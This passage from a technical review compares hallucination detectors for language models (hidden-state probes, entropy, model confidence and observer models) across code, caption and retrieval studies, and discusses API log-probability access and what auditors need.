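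| Verdict, gpt-oss | 0.569 / 0.829 | 0.598 / 0.478 | 0.544 / 0.476 | 0.542 / 0.774 | 0.536 / 0.668 |

When the benchmark and language stay the same, the probe outperforms confidence in every row. When the benchmark changes, it trails confidence in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.15, and ties in the other. A change of language reduces the probe's performance less. Its lead in predicting program correctness shrinks from 0.12 to a statistically insignificant 0.035 for Qwen, and from 0.16 to almost nothing for gpt-oss. On gpt-oss's verdicts, however, the probe still leads by 0.13 in a new language because confidence is close to chance.

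Confidence is an untrained score, so it can't be hurt by training on the wrong data, and its performance varies little with the language. It still works better on some datasets than others. For Qwen's programs, it scores 0.815 on LiveCodeBench and 0.65 on BigCodeBench.

### Hard problems and wrong answers

Much of what the code probes detect is problem difficulty. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine pass on the first but only one on the second. A detector that gives every program for the first problem a score of 1 and every program for the second a score of 0 can't distinguish between programs for the same problem. It still has an AUC of 0.90, because it ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of a passing and a failing program correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one wrongly.

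Campos and colleagues tested detectors of program correctness under language shift. The AUCs were 0.67 to 0.81 with all problems pooled, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem, where confidence had the highest AUC for Qwen. Without a shift, a probe that read Qwen's hidden state before the model had written any code had a pooled AUC of 0.89, as high as the probe with access to the finished program. Its AUC among programs for the same problem was 0.51.

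Recognising hard problems is useful for deciding which answers need checking, but less so for picking out a false detail within an answer, because all the details may concern the same obscure subject.

Campos and colleagues also tried limiting the probe to six directions in the hidden state, which they chose for their effect on the model's verdict. When they copied the values along these directions from one judging run into another, the second run gave the first one's answer. A probe on these directions predicted Qwen's verdicts in a new language with an AUC of 0.73, against 0.67 for the ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. A probe on six random directions did no better than the ordinary probe.

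So a probe may transfer better if it reads something the model uses. But the method gave no clear advantage for gpt-oss or for predicting whether programs were correct. It also scored below chance on Qwen's verdicts when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

### Position in an image caption

Even untrained detectors can depend on a shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores for detecting objects that a caption mentioned but the image did not contain, using captions of 5,000 images by six models. Two of the scores were surprisal and entropy. The other five came from the model's activations or attention, and none was a trained probe.

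Averaged over the six models, surprisal had an AUC of 0.703 and entropy 0.719, while the internal scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.813. But the position of the object's first token in the caption alone had an AUC of 0.797, or 0.805 when divided by the caption's length. Captions tend to start with large, obvious objects, and hallucinated objects tend to appear later.

To find out which scores relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved it closer to the start of the text. They also tried replacing those sentences with neutral text that kept the mention roughly where it was. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall in two attention-based scores. Those two scores also performed nearly as well when the researchers gave the model a blank gray image instead of the real one.

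Then they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the captions, and the two attention scores fell to near chance. The three scores based on hidden states held up better.

The output scores also added information that the internal scores lacked. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with logistic regression and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would give 0.23, the share of errors. Position and the five internal scores together reached 0.66, and adding surprisal and entropy raised this to 0.71.

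### Why some probes transfer

In contrast to these failures, Obeso and colleagues' linear probes did as well on medical answers as on the long answers they were trained on, and still did well on mathematics. Several differences between the studies could explain why the results differ.

One difference between the probes is the variety of their training data. Obeso and colleagues' 25,000 training answers covered a wide range of subjects, including medicine. The code probes were trained on about a thousand programs from one benchmark or language, and the RAGTruth probes on three prompt formats with very different error rates. Variety seems to matter more than volume, because extra trivia questions did not help Obeso and colleagues' trivia-trained probes catch up on long answers.

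Answer length also matters, partly because it determines what the probe reads. In both the long-answer and the medical tests, the probe scored individual entities in long prose, so the task was the same. From RAGTruth to SQuAD, the responses change from long to short, and the probe gives each whole response one score. If the probe reads only the last token, that token's state may contain different information after a three-word answer than after a page of text.

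The definition of an error can also change. In RAGTruth, a true statement that goes beyond the source is a hallucination, whereas in SQuAD an answer is wrong if it disagrees with the reference. The code study isolates the effect of the definition because it uses the same model, programs and hidden states to predict both program correctness and verdicts. Qwen's probe for program correctness scored 0.656 after moving from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, not far below the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench. The probe for verdicts scored 0.480 after the same move, compared with 0.639 for one trained on BigCodeBench.

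A probe's lead also depends on the output score it is compared with, so the lead can change even if the probe's AUC doesn't, and vice versa. The uncertainty scores were weak on the medical answers, which made them easier for the probe to beat. But confidence, which comes from asking the model directly about its work, reached an AUC of 0.815 for Qwen's programs on LiveCodeBench. A similar self-evaluation was weak on Obeso and colleagues' long answers, so the code results don't imply that asking the model would match a probe on invented citations.

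Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that a detector trained on token scores also performs worse on new datasets and models. Much of the loss therefore comes from training on one kind of data, whether the inputs are activations or token scores. Hidden states may increase the loss, because their thousands of features give a probe more chances to learn a pattern that holds only in the training data. In Vathul and colleagues' test, the probe's performance dropped more on new question sets than the trained entropy detector's did.

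### What to expect on new, unlabelled text

Without labels for the new material, a user cannot measure which detector ranks it better and has to judge by how closely the material resembles the probe's training data. A probe trained on many subjects will probably still outperform entropy on long factual answers. Its lead of about 0.2 on medical answers is probably close to the largest to expect, because that test used the same annotation method as the training data. The probe is more likely to tie or lose on a different kind of task or under a different definition of error. In the code study, changing the benchmark left the probe between 0.15 behind and 0.01 ahead.

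A detector's alarm threshold may not carry over to unfamiliar text, even if the detector still ranks errors above correct details. Its scores may all be higher on the new text, so a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct details in the training domain could then flag 30% of them. Entropy scores can shift in the same way, for instance when the new text allows more choice of wording. The AUC would not reveal this shift because it measures only ranking.

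A small labelled sample helps with both. With 50 false and 50 true details, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to confirm a lead as large as the one on medical answers, or to detect that a probe has fallen to chance, but not to tell whether a probe leads entropy by 0.05. The 50 true details would also give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

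## What the advantage is worth to someone with access to the weights

A developer that serves a model can read its hidden states, token probabilities and text. A customer often gets only the text, and an outside auditor gets whatever the developer agrees to share. The probe's advantage on long answers is therefore useful in practice only to someone who can read hidden states or find a substitute for them.

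### What commercial interfaces return

Some of the newest commercial models return no token probabilities. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, current in October 2026, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers get no log-probabilities from either. It can be turned off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which leaves log-probabilities possible when it is off.

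Where OpenAI returns token log-probabilities, they are an optional output, according to its *Create a model response* page. Each token comes with its log-probability and up to 20 of the most probable candidates at that position. A user on OpenAI's forum posted a working request for 20 candidates from GPT-4.1 nano, an older and smaller model, in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*

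Google's support for token probabilities is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to print the log-probabilities of chosen and alternative tokens on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The reference documentation for LangChain, a library for building on language models, says that Google's models can return 1 to 20 candidates. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, J_Kvt reported getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, although the same request worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user said the feature had worked until that day and posted an error message stating that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support it. Someone replied that it had stopped working on 2.5 as well. These users' reports partly conflict, so anyone planning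 a detector around Gemini's token scores would need to test the exact model and interface first.

Twenty candidates per position are enough for most of the detectors trained on output scores. Goldshtein and colleagues use ten, WEPR uses 15 and HALT uses 20. The chosen token's log-probability gives its surprisal exactly, and the candidates usually give a good approximation of the entropy. Suppose the top 20 hold 98% of the probability and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The missing 2% adds most to the entropy if it is spread evenly over the remaining tokens, and even then it adds only about

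$$0.02 \times \log\frac{100{,}000}{0.02} = 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

A customer who sees only the top 20 token probabilities therefore loses little of the benefit of entropy and surprisal, but much of the information in the full output. The complete set of logits nearly determines the last-layer hidden state, a vector with 4,096 entries that can't be recovered from 20 numbers.

### A thousand entities

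Suppose a model's long answers contain 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 100 are fabricated. The table applies the recall that Obeso and colleagues measured for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact, with each detector's threshold set to flag 10% of the true entities, which here means 90 false alarms.

| Detector | What it needs from the model | Fabrications caught | Fabrications missed | Share of flags that are correct |
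|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Token probabilities | 30 | 70 | 25% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more samples per entity | 39 | 61 | 30% |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 65 | 35 | 42% |
| LoRA probe | Hidden states and added weights | 72 | 28 | 44% |

On these figures, a developer that replaces entropy with a linear probe catches 35 more fabrications for the same number of false alarms. That gain matters to a reader of the answers, but more than half the probe's flags are still wrong, and it misses a third of the fabrications. Its flags are less reliable still for a model that seldom fabricates. With 20 fabrications among the 1,000 entities, the probe would catch 13 and entropy six, each with 98 false alarms, so only about one in eight of the probe's flags would be correct.

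Some of the 35 extra catches probably come from the probe's training on labels. By the earlier estimate, such training closes a quarter to three fifths of the gap in AUC. If it closed the same share of the gap in recall, a classifier trained on token scores would catch 39 to 51 fabrications, 14 to 26 fewer than the linear probe. Nobody has measured this for long answers, and the share may differ between AUC and recall.

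A developer can also act on a score before the user sees the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever any token's LoRA probe score passed 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B answered 761 of every 1,000 questions, 212 correctly and 549 wrongly. With it, the model answered 191, 96 correctly and 95 wrongly. The rule removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones, a loss that Obeso and colleagues consider too large for ordinary use.

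The experiment did not include the same test with an entropy threshold. Entropy does well on short answers and might have achieved a similar trade-off, so the experiment is weak evidence of what access to hidden states was worth. It does show that a detector with a high AUC can still be too crude to control a model's output.

### Computing time and labels

Once trained, a linear probe takes almost no computation to run. The model has already computed the hidden state, so for a state of 4,096 numbers the probe needs only 4,096 multiplications per token. An eight-billion-parameter model does about eight billion multiplications to produce that token, roughly two million times as many. Entropy takes about as little computation as the probe if the program already has the probabilities.

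Semantic entropy takes far more computation in long answers, because every entity needs its own samples. The version in the head-to-head test generates up to 100 extra tokens for a typical five-token entity. An answer with 50 entities could need 5,000 extra tokens, while the answers themselves are only one or two thousand tokens long. Clustering adds more computation, because ten continuations per entity make 45 pairs to compare for meaning, or 2,250 pairs for 50 entities.

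The main cost of a probe is labelling its training data. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet check long answers by web search, which cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds per answer. Labelling the around 22,000 answers used for their main probes cost roughly $15,000. Training was much cheaper, taking less than two hours on one H100 graphics processor for the 8B model's LoRA probe.

Smaller labelling budgets seem to work too. For three other models, with seven to 24 billion parameters, Obeso and colleagues trained each probe on only 2,000 long answers, or about $1,400 worth of labels. The linear probes reached AUCs of 0.820 to 0.848 on LongFact, compared with 0.854 and 0.867 for the two main models. A developer may not even need to label its own model's answers. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as on Mistral's own, with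 differences of at most 0.02. Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled data, so someone with a comparable open model could start from that. But they report this swap for only one probe, and a specialised use would still need its own labels.

Detectors trained on token scores also need labels, so needing labels is a disadvantage of probes only relative to plain entropy. Even plain entropy needs a few hundred labelled items if the user wants a known false-alarm rate.

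A LoRA probe's adapters also change the model's writing. GPT-4.1 compared answers from Llama-3.1-8B with and without adapters. It preferred the adapted model's answers 36% of the time when the adapters were trained without the penalty on changed outputs, and 53% when they were trained with it. A developer who wants no change at all can use the linear probe, or generate the text without the adapters and then run it through the adapted model in a separate pass.

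Someone with only a handful of claims to check doesn't need access to the model, because they can pay for the same web search or look up a citation by hand. But checking 100,000 answers by search at $0.70 each would cost $70,000, and each check takes far longer than the model takes to write its next sentence. A probe saves money when there is a large volume of text to screen, and its flags can help users choose which items to search.

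### Reading one model's text with another

A customer who can't access a model's hidden states can still run the model's text through an open model and read the open model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a LoRA probe on each model's own answers, then used it to score answers by the other four. The probes' AUC on the other models' answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on their own model's answers.

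That loss is small compared with the lead over token scores. On LongFact, the LoRA probes beat the best uncertainty score by 0.13 for the 8B model and 0.19 for the 70B model, so a reading model that loses 0.04 still keeps more than two thirds of the lead. For models like these, a customer with only the text and an open model to read it could detect fabrications better than a customer with the generator's token probabilities. Much of the probe's advantage would then come from having some knowledge of the subject and having learned from labels what false details look like, rather than from private information in the generator's activations.

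The reader's detector still uses hidden states, however, so the result shows only that they need not come from the generator, not that a detector can do without them. The two detectors could also reach the same AUC using different information. The generator's states may hold a signal unavailable to the reader, while the reader's states make up for it by encoding facts the generator got wrong. Testing this requires adding the generator's states to the reader's. Tan and colleagues did so on short answers and gained very little with a 70B reader, but nobody has published that test for long answers.

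Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and that every probe did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that a small model may encode too little knowledge for its probe to classify a larger model's correct details as correct. Probes on larger models also have larger adapters, which may partly explain their better results. Either way, detection would probably be hardest for customers of a leading commercial model, who would have to run the probe on a model that encodes less knowledge than the one that wrote the text. None of the five models tested represents that case.

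In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) come closer to it because they use the source-based answers in RAGTruth, and two of the six models that wrote those answers, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are closed. An open model, the "observer", reads the source, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, reduce the average to 512 numbers and fit a logistic regression to 15,090 labelled answers.

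With four observer models of three to 14 billion parameters, the AUC on 2,700 test answers was between 0.879 and 0.894, and it rose with the observer's size. As Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge, these figures overstate the method's performance, because the models that wrote the answers hallucinate at very different rates, from 9% of answers for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B. Based on the six published rates, a detector that only identified which model wrote each answer would have an AUC of about 0.72. When the AUC is computed separately for each writer, which removes that shortcut, the best observer still averages 0.857. It scores 0.811 on GPT-4 and 0.824 on GPT-3.5-turbo, lower than on any of the four open writers. These two figures are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

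All six models that wrote the answers also appear in the training data, so Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe leaving out one model at a time. The drop in performance was too small to measure reliably, and they put its upper bound at about 0.02. This is good evidence that a probe can work on answers from a model that was not in its training data, at least among models from 2023.

With the default settings and all 5,120 numbers in the largest observer's state, the classifier fitted its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on new ones. Reducing the state to 512 numbers raised the score to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights did as well without the reduction. This makes overfitting an even more likely reason for Itkin's poor results from hidden states on the same dataset, although he scored single words and used the writers' own states rather than an observer's.

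How the observer is used also matters. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether the source failed to support any part of the answer, the probability of a "Yes" gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, so better prompts would probably narrow the gap. A fairer comparison is with LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters trained on the same collection to mark unsupported spans. Its AUC was 0.864, 0.030 below the best observer, so a trained model that reads only text can detect most of what the observer detects. The two approaches make partly different mistakes, since averaging their scores raised the AUC to 0.924.

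The study supports a narrower conclusion about fabricated facts. In RAGTruth, the observer reads the source, which contains the evidence, so the writer's memory adds little. When a model answers from memory and invents a birth year, the text contains no such evidence. Rathmayr and colleagues also did not run a probe on the writers' own hidden states, so their results show that a detector can be useful without those states, but not what it loses without them.

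Researchers sometimes call such methods black-box, which can hide how much they depend on another model's internals. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, use only one response and no token probabilities from the model under test. They convert the response into a sequence of vectors, several of them final-layer hidden states of open models. They fit one linear predictor to correct answers and another to hallucinated ones, and flag a response if the second predicts its next vectors better. The method needs nothing from the model under test beyond its response, but like the observer probe, it needs labelled examples and an open model to process the text.

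Reading with a second model requires an extra pass over the text. For the observers, that took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100 graphics processor, which is slow compared with a probe in the generating model but fast compared with repeated sampling. The observer also gives each finished answer a single score, so it cannot locate the false date or stop it from appearing. Obeso and colleagues used LoRA readers that score each token.

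### Access for auditors

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more than query access to a model. It argues that auditors with the weights, activations and gradients can attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. It also argues that auditors should see documentation, training data and internal test results, and should disclose what access they had. Developers have reasons to resist, since leaked weights cannot be recalled and internal details are trade secrets. The paper responds that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk low, for example by having auditors work on the developer's premises.

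Hallucination detection supports only part of this argument, and how much depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor doesn't need a detector to estimate how often a model fabricates. Checking the model's answers about a random sample of 1,000 entities against reliable sources would estimate a true rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. This requires only the model's text and avoids the mistakes that any detector makes.

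Hidden states are more useful when an auditor wants to collect as many fabrications as possible from a limited number of checks, perhaps to see whether they cluster in medical or legal answers. In the example with 1,000 entities, 100 checks would find about ten fabrications if the items were chosen at random, 25 if they were flagged by entropy and 42 if they were flagged by a linear probe. But the auditor might get most of this benefit from an open model that reads the text, and the collection would be skewed towards the kind of error the detector catches most easily.

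Access is most clearly needed when a developer relies on a probe as a safeguard and claims a certain accuracy for it. A probe can do well on its developer's test set and fail on another kind of task, as happened with the code probes, and the developer's own figures would not show this failure. An auditor has to run the probe on new prompts with independently checked labels. That requires the probe's scores, which the developer could return without handing over weights or activations. With the activations, the auditor could also test whether the probe had learned a shortcut, such as relying on the format of the prompt.

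The evidence is weakest for the claim that a model's activations reveal fabrications that no outside method could find. On the tasks that Li, Ma and Wang tested, an auditor with token scores, repeated samples and a classifier would gain only 0.002 to 0.060 in AUC from hidden states, far less than the gap between a probe and plain entropy suggests. An auditor who gets only text from the interface has more to gain, because detection methods that don't use hidden states are weaker without token scores and samples. A provider that withholds token probabilities therefore makes access to hidden states more valuable to an outside auditor.

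This does not affect the rest of Casper and colleagues' case, which involves attacks, fine-tuning and the search for concealed behaviour. An auditor usually cannot settle those questions by looking something up, as they could with a wrong date. For hallucinations, the useful experiment would give three teams the same long answers from a large commercial model and the same hand-checked labels. The first team would get the text and an open reader, the second would also get token probabilities, and the third would get all of that plus the model's activations. The difference between the second and third teams' results would be the value of white-box access for detecting hallucinations.
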